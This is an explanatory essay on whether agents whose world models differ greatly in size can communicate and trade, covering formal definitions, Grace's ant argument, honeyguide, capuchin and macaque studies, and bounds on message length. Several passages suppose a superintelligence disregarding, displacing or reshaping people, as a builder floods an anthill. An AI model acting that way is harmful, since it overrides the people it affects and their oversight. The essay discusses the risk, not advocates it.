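# Communication and trade between agents whose world models differ vastly in scale

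## What does it mean for one agent's world model to be far larger than another's?

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2023) describes an exchange that often comes up in conversations about advanced AI. One person says of a future AI, "Perhaps it will trade with us," and the other answers, "We don't trade with ants."

That exchange raises the general question of whether an agent with a rich picture of what the world contains and how it works can talk, bargain and cooperate with one whose picture is vastly smaller. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as an ant, a person, a company or a computer program. Ants and people are the stock example, but the same question arises for a vet and a dog, and for people and a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people in practically every domain. The question is hard to answer while "larger"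 and "talk" are vague, so this section defines those terms first.

### World models

An agent's world model is what it uses to tell situations apart and predict the results of its actions. A driver who expects her car to slide if she brakes hard on ice is using a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds that AI researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that helps an agent understand, predict or decide. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, quoted in *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025), equates world models with common sense, the knowledge of what is likely, what is plausible and what is impossible.

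Even a large world model leaves things out, so size is a matter of degree. Zhu's example is a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures what is relevant to the weather forecast and can ignore the rest.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a tighter definition. Take an environment that is always in one of a finite number of states. For each state and each action there is some probability P that a given state comes next. A world model is then a set of estimates of these probabilities whose errors stay below some limit. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, whether or not anyone built one into it. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. A competent agent goes for the one it is likelier to reach,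 so enough of these choices pin down the probabilities. The error of the model that an observer can recover this way is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can string together, and δ is its shortfall: it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Suppose δ is zero and some action works half the time. An agent that can handle 51 sub-goals must have that probability right to within 0.1. To force the error down to 0.01 takes 5,001 sub-goals. Longer plans, in short, need a finer model.

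But if an event happens one time in a hundred, the agent with 51 sub-goals may misjudge its probability by about 0.02. That error is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem allows the agent's world model to leave the event out altogether. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that the rules never change, conditions more favorable than any real agent faces.

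### Coarsening and ontology

We call the agent with the richer world model the larger agent and the other the smaller agent, regardless of their physical size, wealth or force.

Suppose a driver tells five kinds of road apart: dry, wet, snowy, icy and flooded. A small child in the car knows only "fine" roads, which are dry or wet, and "bad" roads, which are all the others. The child's scheme is a coarsening of the driver's, meaning that it merges some situations the driver's scheme keeps apart. Each of the driver's five kinds falls wholly inside one of the child's two, so anyone who knows what the driver would call the road can work out what the child would call it, but not the reverse. The child isn't wrong about anything, but can't plan differently for ice and for a flood, although ice calls for gentle braking and a flood for turning round.

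The child loses more by having two cells instead of five than those numbers suggest. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) model an agent as able to conceive of exactly what it can assemble from whole cells of its own division. With two cells, the child has four possible claims about the road: that it is fine, that it is bad, that it is one or the other, and that it is neither. The last two are useless. Five cells give the driver 32 claims, and ten would give 1,024, because each extra cell doubles the number. Only the driver's claims include "The road is icy."

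Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, derives such divisions from an agent's memory. Two histories of observations count as the same for an agent if, under every strategy its memory can hold, both lead to the same distribution of future observations. In a simulated environment with five states, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 classes of history, while an agent with one memory state distinguished 289, each made up of one or more of the 781. Nixon uses such counts to calculate a critical rate, the number of bits per step below which the smaller agent cannot recover what the larger one intends.

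For some pairs of agents, neither model contains the other. Suppose a second passenger has his eyes shut and can only tell splashing roads (wet, flooded) from the rest by the sound of the tyres. His scheme is also a coarsening of the driver's, but neither passenger's scheme is a coarsening of the other's. Most real pairs are probably a bit like this. A dog, for example, smells things its owner can't. Nixon leaves open the case where each agent sees aspects of the world that the other misses. "Larger" has a strict meaning only where one model contains the other, and elsewhere it loosely means that one model covers much more.

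An ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. A world model combines this vocabulary with predictions, so two drivers may share the same list of five kinds of road but disagree about how far a car slides on ice.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the word for the model as a whole and describes what happens when an agent has to replace it. An agent schooled in classical physics thinks of a room's temperature as the movement of its atoms. Move it to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the new description may not mention atoms at all. That is a different list of things rather than a finer version of the old one. The same can happen on a tiny scale. One of de Blanc's agents believes that it stands in a corridor with four places and then learns that there are five. A program searched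 for the best translation between the two pictures. The ends matched the ends and their neighbours matched their neighbours, but the middle place of the five came out as roughly half the second and half the third of the old four. Since it fits inside no single old place, the four-place picture isn't a coarsening of the five-place one.

### What "smarter" runs together

When people say that one agent is much smarter than another, they may have any of four gaps in mind.

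The driver and the child both attend to the state of the road, but the driver makes finer distinctions. A wine taster differs in the same way from someone who knows only "sweet" and "dry".

The gap is different when one agent's model lacks a whole variable. A household in 1700 could tell warm rooms from cold ones and smoky rooms from clear ones, but two rooms could be alike in both respects while one was full of carbon monoxide. Formally, this is also a coarsening, because the household's model merges situations that differ only in the missing variable. But the household couldn't discover carbon monoxide by measuring temperature more carefully. It is a separate question whether a visitor could explain carbon monoxide to them using ideas they already had.

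Economists and logicians call this condition unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed lacks information, but she knows what she is missing. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that the missing notion appears only in an outsider's description, and that from the agent's own point of view there is no such proposition. A smaller agent can still suspect that its world model has gaps without being able to identify one. Fritz and Lederman construct a small model in which an agent knows that she is unaware of something, but there is no particular thing she knows she is unaware of.

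"Unaware" also covers milder conditions than lacking a concept, and Fritz and Lederman separate them with a Sherlock Holmes story. Inspector Gregory gives no thought to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night until Holmes mentions it. A remark is enough because Gregory already has every concept he needs, whereas a remark about black holes wouldn't help someone who lacks the concept of a black hole. Gregory may also have all the concepts in a formula and still be unable to work out whether it is true, if the formula is an enormously long one built from the sentence about the dog using only "not" and "and".

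In that case, Gregory lacks computation. Standard logics of knowledge assume that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. No real agent does, so Halpern and Pucella compare ways of dropping that assumption. One of their examples is an eavesdropper who cannot factor a large number. Anyone given the number 8,051 has all the information needed to find its factors, but most people would need a while to find 83 and 97, and they would never factor a number of several hundred digits by hand.

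Two agents can have the same facts but different world models. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The first is a good pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. An observer with limited computing time and no seed can't distinguish the string from noise. The second is AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of a board game and no human games to learn from, and came to play better than any person. It started with the same facts as a beginner who has the rulebook.

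The agent with less computing power may even have concepts that the other can do without. Finzi and colleagues describe the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules forward, while one with less has to notice that certain shapes persist and move, and use those shapes to predict what happens next.

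The last gap is speed. The entry *Speed superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum defines the term as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a system, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For a mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours, a ten-second pause in conversation would last nearly three hours. Giving the slower agent more time closes a gap of pure speed, as a longer clock does for a slow chess player, but it does little for an agent whose model lacks a variable. When there's a deadline, a gap in speed is hard to separate from a gap in computation, because the faster agent gets through more steps before it.

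All of these differ from a gap in power, if power means the ability to get one's way. A hiker who meets a bear has a much larger world model than the bear but is in a much weaker position. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also separate capability from power, and attribute human power to tool use rather than raw intelligence. A richer world model may still help an agent gain power over time. People exceed ants in almost everything at once (Grace's phrase for the usual picture is "big, powerful and smart"), so we can't tell which of these differences explains why people don't trade with ants.

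### Levels of contact

"Communication" also covers very different things. In its least demanding sense, it is a signal that changes behaviour. When someone claps and the pigeons leave the café table, the pigeons don't have to understand that anybody meant anything by it.

An instruction, such as "take the second left", picks out one action among several. That instruction works only if the hearer divides streets and turnings roughly as the speaker does. An explanation changes the hearer's world model, so that she can act well in cases nobody mentioned. For example, after a mechanic explains that a car pulls to one side because of a soft tyre, its owner checks the tyres whenever the steering feels odd.

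To strike a bargain, each side has to understand an offer of the form "if you do this, I'll do that" and be able to refuse it. When two people at a flea market agree on ten pounds for a lamp, they swap the lamp and money at once, so neither needs to trust the other for long. A binding promise spreads the exchange over time. If a roofer takes a deposit in March for work in June, both sides must remember the terms, the roofer must still be around in June, and the customer needs some reason to believe him, such as a court or his local reputation.

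The order is rough, and a pair of agents can skip a level. For example, people strike a bargain without an explanation when they buy antibiotics with no idea how the drug kills bacteria. Different gaps also block different kinds of contact. The household of 1700 could follow the instruction "when this bell rings, open the windows", but an explanation of the bell would require the variable missing from their world model. A large gap in speed would still allow explanation but make haggling very tedious for one side.

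### Why the question bears on AI

People direct AI systems by instructing them, rating their answers and reading their explanations. If those systems come to have much larger world models than people, people will be the agents with the smaller models in all of these exchanges. Minai expects future AI agents to differ from us in body, senses and vulnerabilities, and potentially to far exceed us in memory and processing. People and these agents would then typically have no common framework for agreeing on values, just as people and other animals have none. Minai adds that we at least recognise animals' motives. For example, a bird flies off because it is afraid, and we run from danger too.

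That is a forecast. Today's language models learn from internet-scale text, which, as Zhu notes, is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Since people wrote most of this text, the models learn a good part of the human ontology from it. It is harder to say how far human and AI world models differ in size. Nixon lists a human overseer and a frontier AI model among the pairs to which the theory should apply, with the human having the smaller world model, but treats how many classes each distinguishes as an open problem.

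## What do ants and other animals show about trade across such a gap?

### The argument from ants

The best-known uses of the ant comparison are about building sites rather than trade. In 2015, someone on Reddit asked the physicist Stephen Hawking to clarify his view of the danger from AI. According to CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015), he replied that the real risk was competence, not malice. He said it would be "too bad for the ants" if a hydroelectric project were going to flood their anthill, even though the person in charge had nothing against them.

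The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris made the same point in a TED talk the following year. Davey (2016) reports that Harris did not expect armies of malicious robots. In the version TED published, Harris says that people sometimes go out of their way to spare ants, stepping over them on the pavement, but destroy them without a qualm when they are in the way of a building.

Both warnings were conditional. Hawking expected trouble if an AI's goals differed from ours, and Harris thought even a slight difference might be enough. Neither considered whether the ants could offer the builder something in exchange for putting the dam elsewhere. The claim "We don't trade with ants" is meant to rule out that possibility. An agent that wants a piece of land may still spare its inhabitants if it cares about them, if they can resist, or if they have something to offer. People seem to have none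 of these reasons to spare ants, and the worry is that a superintelligence would have none of them to spare people.

Grace disputes only the last. She takes the usual reasoning to be that ants have nothing people want, that people could take it if ants did, and that people can do anything ants can do and do it better.

### Grace's reply

Grace argues that a strong party can't always steal instead of trading, as it could if trade were only a swap of objects with fixed values. Most of what ants could offer is work, which is hard to get from them by force. Someone who attacks a colony ends up with dead ants, some dirt and a little food.

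Ants could do many jobs for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into cracks, digging tunnels, or checking inside walls for smoke. Farmers have used them against pests since about AD 400. Ants could also leave people's houses, which would save both sides trouble.

Grace then estimates a wage. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms a day, which costs around $3 if the ants will accept sugar. Grace raises this to $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a carcass in weeks. If the carcass weighs 1.5 kilograms and the job takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams. So the ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, which would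 buy less than nine minutes of a human cleaner's time at the $35 an hour she quotes.

This estimate is rough and, if anything, overstates what the ants would cost. At 2 milligrams each, 70 grams would feed only 35,000 ants, so the colony on the carcass either had other food or was far smaller than a million. If it was that small, the daily wage would be less than 20 cents.

The estimate doesn't account for control over what the ants do. Ants already carry off crumbs for nothing, but cafeteria owners poison them because they also get into the sugar. An owner might well pay ants to clean the floor after closing time and stay out of the kitchen, but has no way to propose this to them.

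Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or get them to see that we would give them something in return. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and that an ant may not have enough memory or identity to keep a commitment it made five minutes ago. But simple trades wouldn't need much. Both sides would gain if people could get across that a plate of honey would appear in the garden once every ant had left the house.

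Grace concludes that the main reason we don't trade with ants, that we can't communicate with them, won't apply between AI systems and people, because they can communicate. Communication would also help in Hawking's anthill example. An engineer who could tell the ants when to leave and which way to go would lose almost nothing by doing so, and the colony would survive, though it would still lose its hill.

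### Objections to the reply

One of several objections in the comments on the essay is that ants lack more than a language. Ants are physically able to do most of the jobs on Grace's list, but a colony can't think flexibly enough to do them, or organize itself around a task it didn't evolve to do. People get useful work out of insects mainly when the job is almost exactly what the insects already do, as when bees make honey. On this view, ants can't communicate with us because they can't think at the required level, and a superintelligence might find us limited in the same way.

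I think this objection is partly right, but even a little flexibility can make an agent much more useful. Suppose an ant colony had the mind of a dog. A trainer could probably teach it to search a wall for smoke by rewarding one response to one cue, and the colony wouldn't need to know why anyone cares about smoke. So there seems to be a threshold, perhaps around the level of a dog, above which a much smaller agent is worth dealing with for some jobs. People are well above it. The objection still applies to jobs that people can't grasp at all, and a superintelligence might have many of those.

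Communication also doesn't help an agent that has nothing to sell. Even a reliable colony that could talk would lose its contract to a machine that cleaned the pipe for less. Likewise, even if people kept every promise, a superintelligence might have to spend more food and space on them than it would spend in resources on a machine that did the same work. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She doubts that this will happen just when AI becomes very powerful, and expects people to have niche uses for a while. She adds that even an unskilled creature can be useful by getting out of the way, so that nobody has to kill it. But a buyer who cares only about money won't pay more for this than it would cost to kill the creature, so if poisoning a colony costs $20, they won't leave out $25 worth of honey to get it to move.

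The objection from domestication is different, because people can already communicate with dogs and it isn't clear that they trade with them. A film dog gets food and affection even if it earns millions for its trainer. People got cooperative dogs by breeding wolves over many generations into animals that want to please, rather than by offering wolves more in exchange for cooperating.

Some readers replied that owners do care what their animals want, and spend heavily on their health. Others count domestication as an exchange, in which a species supplies labor or company and gets food, shelter and larger numbers. But a bargain, as defined earlier, needs a party that can refuse, and although a dog can refuse to shake hands for a treat, no dog ever had the chance to refuse selective breeding. This is a serious problem for Grace's conclusion, even if she is right about ants, because a larger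 agent may find it easier to change the other side than to trade with it.

### Animals that deal with people

These objections turn on what actually happens between people and animals, and here there is some good evidence.

In the simplest case, beekeepers use smoke to manipulate bees without offering them anything. Alarmed bees release pheromones, chemicals that rouse the rest of the nest to attack. Smoke masks these pheromones, according to Popular Science's *Birds And Humans ‘Talk’ To Each Other To Outsmart Bees*, so the bees are less likely to sting. Smoke also prompts bees to fill up on honey as if they were about to abandon a burning nest, which would be sensible in a forest fire, but here there is no fire. The beekeeper knows fairly well how bees react, while the bees presumably have no model of beekeepers. This is the lowest level of contact, a signal that changes behavior. Grace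 treats communication as what makes trade possible, but an agent with a larger world model can also use it to get what it wants without trading.

Honey hunters also use smoke, and in parts of Africa they work with the greater honeyguide, a small brown bird that eats beeswax. The bird knows where wild bees nest but can't safely get at the wax. People can smoke the bees out and chop the nest open, but have trouble finding it. So the bird chatters to attract someone's attention and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The people take the honey and the bird eats the wax. Nobody trains or coerces the birds, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016), and a Portuguese missionary described the practice as early as 1588.

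The signals run in both directions. Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique call the birds with a loud trill and a grunt, "brrr-hm". The biologist Claire Spottiswoode wanted to know whether birds take this call to mean that someone is looking for bees' nests, or only that people are nearby (BBC, *Wild birds 'come when called' to help hunt honey*). She walked with two hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each. On each search, a loudspeaker played one kind of sound every seven seconds, either the honey-hunting call, a Yao speaker saying words such as his own name, or the calls of a dove (Science News, *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*). *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg, 2016) reports that the honey-hunting call raised the chance that a bird would guide them from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of being led to a nest from 17% to 54%.

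Hadza hunters in Tanzania call the same species with a melodic whistle. For *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, Spottiswoode and Wood (2023) played both calls in both countries, along with recordings of hunters calling out their own names.

| Sound | Searches that drew a guiding bird, Tanzania (Hadza area) | Searches that drew a guiding bird, Mozambique (Yao area) |
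|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Hunter's name | 26.1% | 50% |

The birds most likely learn the call of the people they live among. If they had an inborn liking for both calls, they should have answered both everywhere. Spottiswoode and Wood also found that each sound faded with distance at about the same rate in both places, so the birds weren't just failing to hear the foreign call. Nobody has yet tested whether they learn the call from one another.

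Hunters find more nests when they use the local call. Hadza hunters find about 3.3 nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without. Spottiswoode and Wood combined those rates with the response rates above and estimated that a hunter in the Hadza area would find about 2.8 nests an hour by whistling and about 1.2 by using the Yao call. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each side does best by matching what the other already does. The signal may not be entirely arbitrary, though. Hadza men also hunt game on these trips, and they told the researchers that they whistle partly to sound like birds.

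So two species with very different world models can share a small code about one subject. The bird even does something like giving an instruction, although it is the smaller agent. But neither side has to understand an offer. Opening a nest for its honey also exposes the wax, so the bird normally gets the wax without anyone promising it.

Some hunters do fail to reward the bird, but it probably doesn't take revenge by leading them to a lion or a snake, as an old belief holds. Such revenge would be a primitive way to enforce a bargain. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025), a study of Yao honey hunters and honeyguides, confirms that the birds sometimes lead people to animals other than bees, but concludes that they probably don't do it as punishment.

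Spottiswoode and Wood list beekeeping, the growth of towns, easier access to refined sugar and the exclusion of people from protected areas as threats to the partnership. None of these involves the signals. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 83 honey hunters and beekeepers and found that people there still commonly hunt with honeyguides, but mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle. The birds try to guide people even in regions where hardly anyone follows them. This is good evidence for the objection about usefulness, that a smaller agent can keep its skill and its means of communication and still lose its trading partners.

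It is harder to say whether people can trade with dogs. An owner can teach a dog to sit, or to keep quiet when the doorbell rings, by giving it a treat each time. These are instructions, but the dog gets something for following them and can ignore them. One reader of Grace's essay would happily give a dog many treats to stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but can't arrange this because the dog would have to understand that the offer covers every future walk. When owners can't make the deal they want, they may use less pleasant training. In New Zealand, for example, trainers teach dogs to avoid kiwi by pairing the birds with something the dogs dislike.

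Adam Smith thought animals could not trade, and remarked that no one had ever seen two dogs agree to swap bones. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, quote the remark and then describe monkeys that learned to use money. Their subjects were six captive capuchins. A monkey entered a chamber with a tray of 12 aluminum discs and an experimenter on either side holding out food. If it put a disc in one experimenter's hand, it got that experimenter's food.

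Chen and colleagues first let three of the monkeys divide their discs between apple and another food they liked about as well. Then they halved the price of apple and cut the budget to nine or ten discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly its old mix. All three bought more apple. Two of them also spent a larger share of their discs on it, one going from 47% to 69% and the other from 42% to 64%. The third spent about half on apple both times, so it may have ignored the price.

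The later tests used five monkeys and only apple. Both experimenters gave either one piece or two, with equal chances, but one first showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the first experimenter in 71% of trials. When both always gave one piece, the monkeys chose the experimenter who had shown one over the experimenter who had shown two in 79% of trials. Chen and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. It also means that the monkeys compared what they got with what they had been shown, and tended to avoid experimenters who repeatedly gave less than they had shown.

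The discs seem to have helped with self-control as well. Monkeys and apes usually fail at tasks where they have to reach for the smaller of two treats to get the larger. The capuchins had no trouble with a similar choice when they paid with discs.

This comes close to a bargain, because the monkeys could refuse. They had plenty of ordinary food and entered the chamber voluntarily. But the market was very artificial, since the experimenters invented the money, taught the monkeys to use it and set all the prices, and data was the only thing of value the monkeys could provide in return.

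Long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu Temple in Bali started trading with people on their own. They steal glasses, phones, hats and shoes from visitors and keep them until temple staff offer food, such as an egg, a cracker or a bag of fruit. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed these exchanges on 273 days. People tried to buy back 98.7% of stolen electronic devices and wallets but only 8.4% of empty containers, and older monkeys tended to choose the objects people valued more. In an experiment with 15 monkeys, the researchers put a hat or shoe beside a phone or a pair of glasses. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials, and adolescents in 68. Juveniles took it in 45, which is close to chance.

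Older monkeys also bargain harder. When they held a phone or glasses, they waited for more food before giving the object back, and were more likely to collect several food items first. Adults were more likely to turn down their least favorite food. The skill takes practice. Juveniles completed 72.4% of their attempted exchanges, while adults completed 92%.

A macaque presumably doesn't know what a phone is for. It has learned only that people badly want such objects back, which is enough to bargain with. So a smaller agent can trade goods whose use its world model doesn't cover. Grace similarly says that productive trade doesn't require sharing all of the smarter creature's concepts.

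But the macaques are collecting ransom. In the trades Grace has in mind, both sides end up better off, whereas here the visitor only gets her own glasses back and someone has to give up an egg. The behavior also may not be purely economic. *Cohort dominance rank and "robbing and bartering" among subadult male long-tailed macaques* (2022), another study of the Uluwatu monkeys, draws attention to the time between theft and exchange, when a monkey holds or plays with the object.

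Even the macaques don't make binding promises. They give up the phone when the food is within reach, and none of these cases shows an animal accepting an explanation from a person or relying on a person's promise about next week. People do both all the time, which is one reason to think that the gap between people and ants is a poor guide to the gap between people and AI. But there may also be kinds of interaction that people can't take part in, just as ants can't take part in a contract.

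### Horses, pets and infants

People who dislike the ant comparison often propose another, and each comes with its own assumptions.

| Comparison | How the two sides communicate | What the larger agent gets | What protects the smaller agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants and builders | Hardly at all | Nothing it knows how to buy | Very little |
| Horses and riders | Commands and training | Labor | Usefulness, then fondness |
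| Pets and owners | Commands, habits and moods | Company | The owner's affection |
| Infant and mother | Crying and smiling | Little practical help | The mother's care |

The gap in world models is wide in every row, so when one person compares us to ants and another compares us to pets, they disagree about whether a superintelligence would need us or care about us.

Anyone who compares people to horses assumes that the smaller agent is useful until something cheaper comes along. Horses understood their riders quite well, but that did not keep them in work once engines could do the same work for less.

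A pet's usefulness hardly matters, because the owner likes having it around. But affection can be selective, so this case is less hopeful than it sounds. People fond of bulldogs bred them into a shape that makes them ill. An AI that enjoyed human company might value only some human traits and remove the rest, or keep a few of us in something like a zoo. Being liked also doesn't mean having a say, since the owner decides what the dog eats and whether it has puppies.

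In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that a mother and her infant were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI. The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on trade. A baby can't bargain and has almost nothing to offer, but its cry gets an adult out of bed. "Controls" is too strong, though, because a mother responds to her baby's needs but often overrules its wishes, for instance when it tries to eat a coin. Evolution also gave her the motive to care, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI the same motive reliably. The gap between mother and child also closes in about twenty years, as the child grows up. Such care need not be for one's own kind, however. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has imagined people who are aligned with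 ants.

### What an analogy can establish

The macaques are a counterexample to the claim that no agent can bargain with another whose world model is vastly larger. Comparing ants and honeyguides shows that neither usefulness nor the ability to communicate is enough for trade by itself. Ants could be useful to us but can't communicate with us, and we don't trade with them. Honeyguides can communicate with us, but people who can buy sugar mostly stop following them.

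Forecasting how AI will behave from these cases is much harder. The larger agent is human in every case, so we can't tell how much of the outcome comes from the size of the gap and how much from traits peculiar to people, such as a sweet tooth or a fondness for dogs. A superintelligence may or may not share those traits, and more examples of people dealing with animals won't settle whether it does. Ants also had no part in making people, whereas people build AI systems, train them largely on human writing and can at least try to influence their goals.

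## How much must the larger agent say to be understood?

Grace is hopeful about trade between people and AI because the two can talk. But talking is of little use if saying anything worthwhile takes years, so it matters how quickly the amount of talk needed grows with the gap between two world models.

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three bits can pick out one of eight possibilities, and R bits can pick out one of 2^R.

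### Separating what the smaller agent merges

Suppose the driver and the child described earlier play a driving game in which the child holds the wheel and the driver says one word at each bend. The child can already see whether the road is fine or bad, so on a bad road the driver only has to distinguish snow, ice and flood. If the driver's code has just two words, at least two of these conditions must share a word, whatever code they choose, and the child will steer the same way in both. If the three conditions are equally common and each needs different steering, the child gets at least a third of the bad bends wrong.

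Nixon proves the general result in the same way, using what mathematicians call a pigeonhole argument. Suppose a class of situations that the smaller agent visits contains r of the larger agent's classes. A message of R bits can take 2^R forms. If r is greater than 2^R, at least two of the larger agent's classes share a message, and the smaller agent can't tell them apart. Each such mix-up adds at least some fixed amount to the error, so no code can reduce the average error to zero.

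Nixon measures error by adding up the differences between the two agents' beliefs about the situation, their choices of action and the rewards they expect. To understand the larger agent in this sense, the smaller one must come to hold similar beliefs and expect similar rewards, as well as choose similar actions.

If each agent's classes all come up equally often, the critical rate is

log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_B|

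where |Q_A| is the number of classes the larger agent distinguishes and |Q_B| the number the smaller one does. For the driver's five kinds of road and the child's two, that is 2.32 − 1, or 1.32 bits per bend. The formula works with an average. Each of the child's two classes holds 2.5 of the driver's on average, but "bad" holds three, and separating three equally likely possibilities takes 1.58 bits.

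For the 781 and 289 classes in the five-state environment described earlier, the formula gives an average of about 1.43 bits per step. This average is less informative than the one for the driving game, because some of the smaller agent's classes contained as many as 43 of the larger agent's. Telling all 43 apart takes 5.4 bits.

The smaller agent there had one memory state. With two, it distinguished 774 classes, and the critical rate fell to 0.01 bits. The environment was too small to need more memory. A history was a run of up to four observations with five possible values each, which makes 781 histories in all, so the larger agent already distinguished them all. An agent can be far more capable than its listener and still have almost nothing to add on a simple subject.

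### What behavior does to the rate

Classes rarely come up equally often. An experienced driver spends most of her time in a few familiar situations, and in those the child's own view of the road may almost determine the driver's class. The relevant quantity is then the uncertainty that remains about the larger agent's class once the smaller agent's class is known. Nixon calculated this for the same pair of agents and found 0.29 bits per step when they acted at random and 0.08 bits when they followed near-optimal strategies.

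A signal can carry less than one bit per step. For example, a warning light that comes on at random in one step out of twenty carries about 0.29 bits per step, and one that comes on in one step out of a hundred carries about 0.08.

| What the message has to achieve (781 classes against 289) | Bits per step |
|---|---|
| Name any of the larger agent's classes from scratch | 9.61 |
| Prevent every mix-up in the smaller agent's most crowded class | 5.4 |
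| Separate merged classes, if all classes are equally common | 1.43 |
| Separate merged classes, with random behavior | 0.29 |
| Separate merged classes, with near-optimal behavior | 0.08 |

Much of the saving comes from what the listener already knows. For near-optimal behavior, a sender who ignored the listener's own view would need 2.39 bits per step, about thirty times as much as one who took it into account.

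Averaging less than one bit per step causes a delay, because the sender has to collect many steps and encode them together. In Nixon's scheme, the smaller agent doesn't act on what it learns about one block of steps until two blocks later. This may be fine for slow changes, but a warning about ice is little help to a driver who has already passed it. An average also gives little weight to rare situations, where mistakes may be worst.

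### What the experiments found

The theorem gives a minimum rate, and the experiments give some idea of how close a real code comes to it. One experiment used RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot moves around a grid and checks rocks to learn whether they are good or bad. The larger agent distinguished 40 classes and the smaller one seven, which gives a critical rate of 2.5 bits. Nixon rounds this up to three.

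Nixon scored misunderstanding as the gap between the two agents' beliefs, which can range from 0 to 2, plus half a point if they chose different actions. Below the critical rate, the score stayed above 0.73. Above it, the score fell to 0.52, which still left the smaller agent far from understanding. In this case, adding a little memory to the smaller agent helped much more than having the larger agent say more. A second memory state brought the lowest score down to 0.17, and a third brought it down to 0.11.

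A further test in the five-state environment is less encouraging. Nixon looked for the smallest whole number of bits per step that would keep the error under a strict limit, which tightened as the histories grew from two to five steps.

| Length of history | Critical rate from counting classes | Bits per step needed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 12 |

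The measured rates are between five and twelve times the critical rate, probably because the sender had to spell out the whole history. At these lengths there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 possible histories, and naming one takes at least 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits respectively, in whole bits. Nixon's practical code ignores what the smaller agent can already see when it groups the larger agent's classes, so it misses the biggest reduction in bits.

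A better code might need far fewer bits. Nixon proves that one exists if each situation is independent of those before it, but argues for it without a full proof when situations depend on the past. The test therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does mean that the critical rate is a poor estimate of the rate two agents would need with an ordinary code.

### Saying only what changes the action

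All these figures count every distinction the larger agent makes, whether or not anything depends on it. That can exaggerate the cost enormously.

Suppose a weather office distinguishes 1,024 kinds of weather, and a fisherman only two, calm and rough. The length of the message he needs depends on how many things he might do, and hardly at all on how much the office knows. The counting formula gives 10 − 1, or nine bits each morning, but he only has to decide whether to go out, and the office can settle that with one bit. If the office improves its model to distinguish a million kinds of weather, the formula rises to about 19 bits, but he still needs only one. If he also wants to know which of 16 fishing grounds to try, he needs four more.

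The larger agent doesn't have to explain everything it knows to give a useful instruction. An engineer whose dam will flood an anthill understands hydrology, property law and concrete, but to tell the ants to evacuate, she only needs to give them a direction and a time.

Nixon recognizes that the count is too high for this reason and leaves the correction as an open problem. The proposed method starts from the larger agent's classes and merges any two that differ little in value, keeping a distinction only if it changes the best action or makes a noticeable difference to the reward. Nobody has yet worked out how much this would save in general. In a related result, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that agents who tell each other only which action they favor reach approximate agreement in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how many dimensions their beliefs have.

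A listener who can reason also needs to hear less. A friend who knows that trains leave every 20 minutes from six in the morning until midnight doesn't need the full timetable. Xu (2026), in *Semantic Channel Theory*, makes this precise for agents that share rules of inference. The sender only has to send a core of facts from which the receiver can derive the rest, and the size of that core determines the length of the message.

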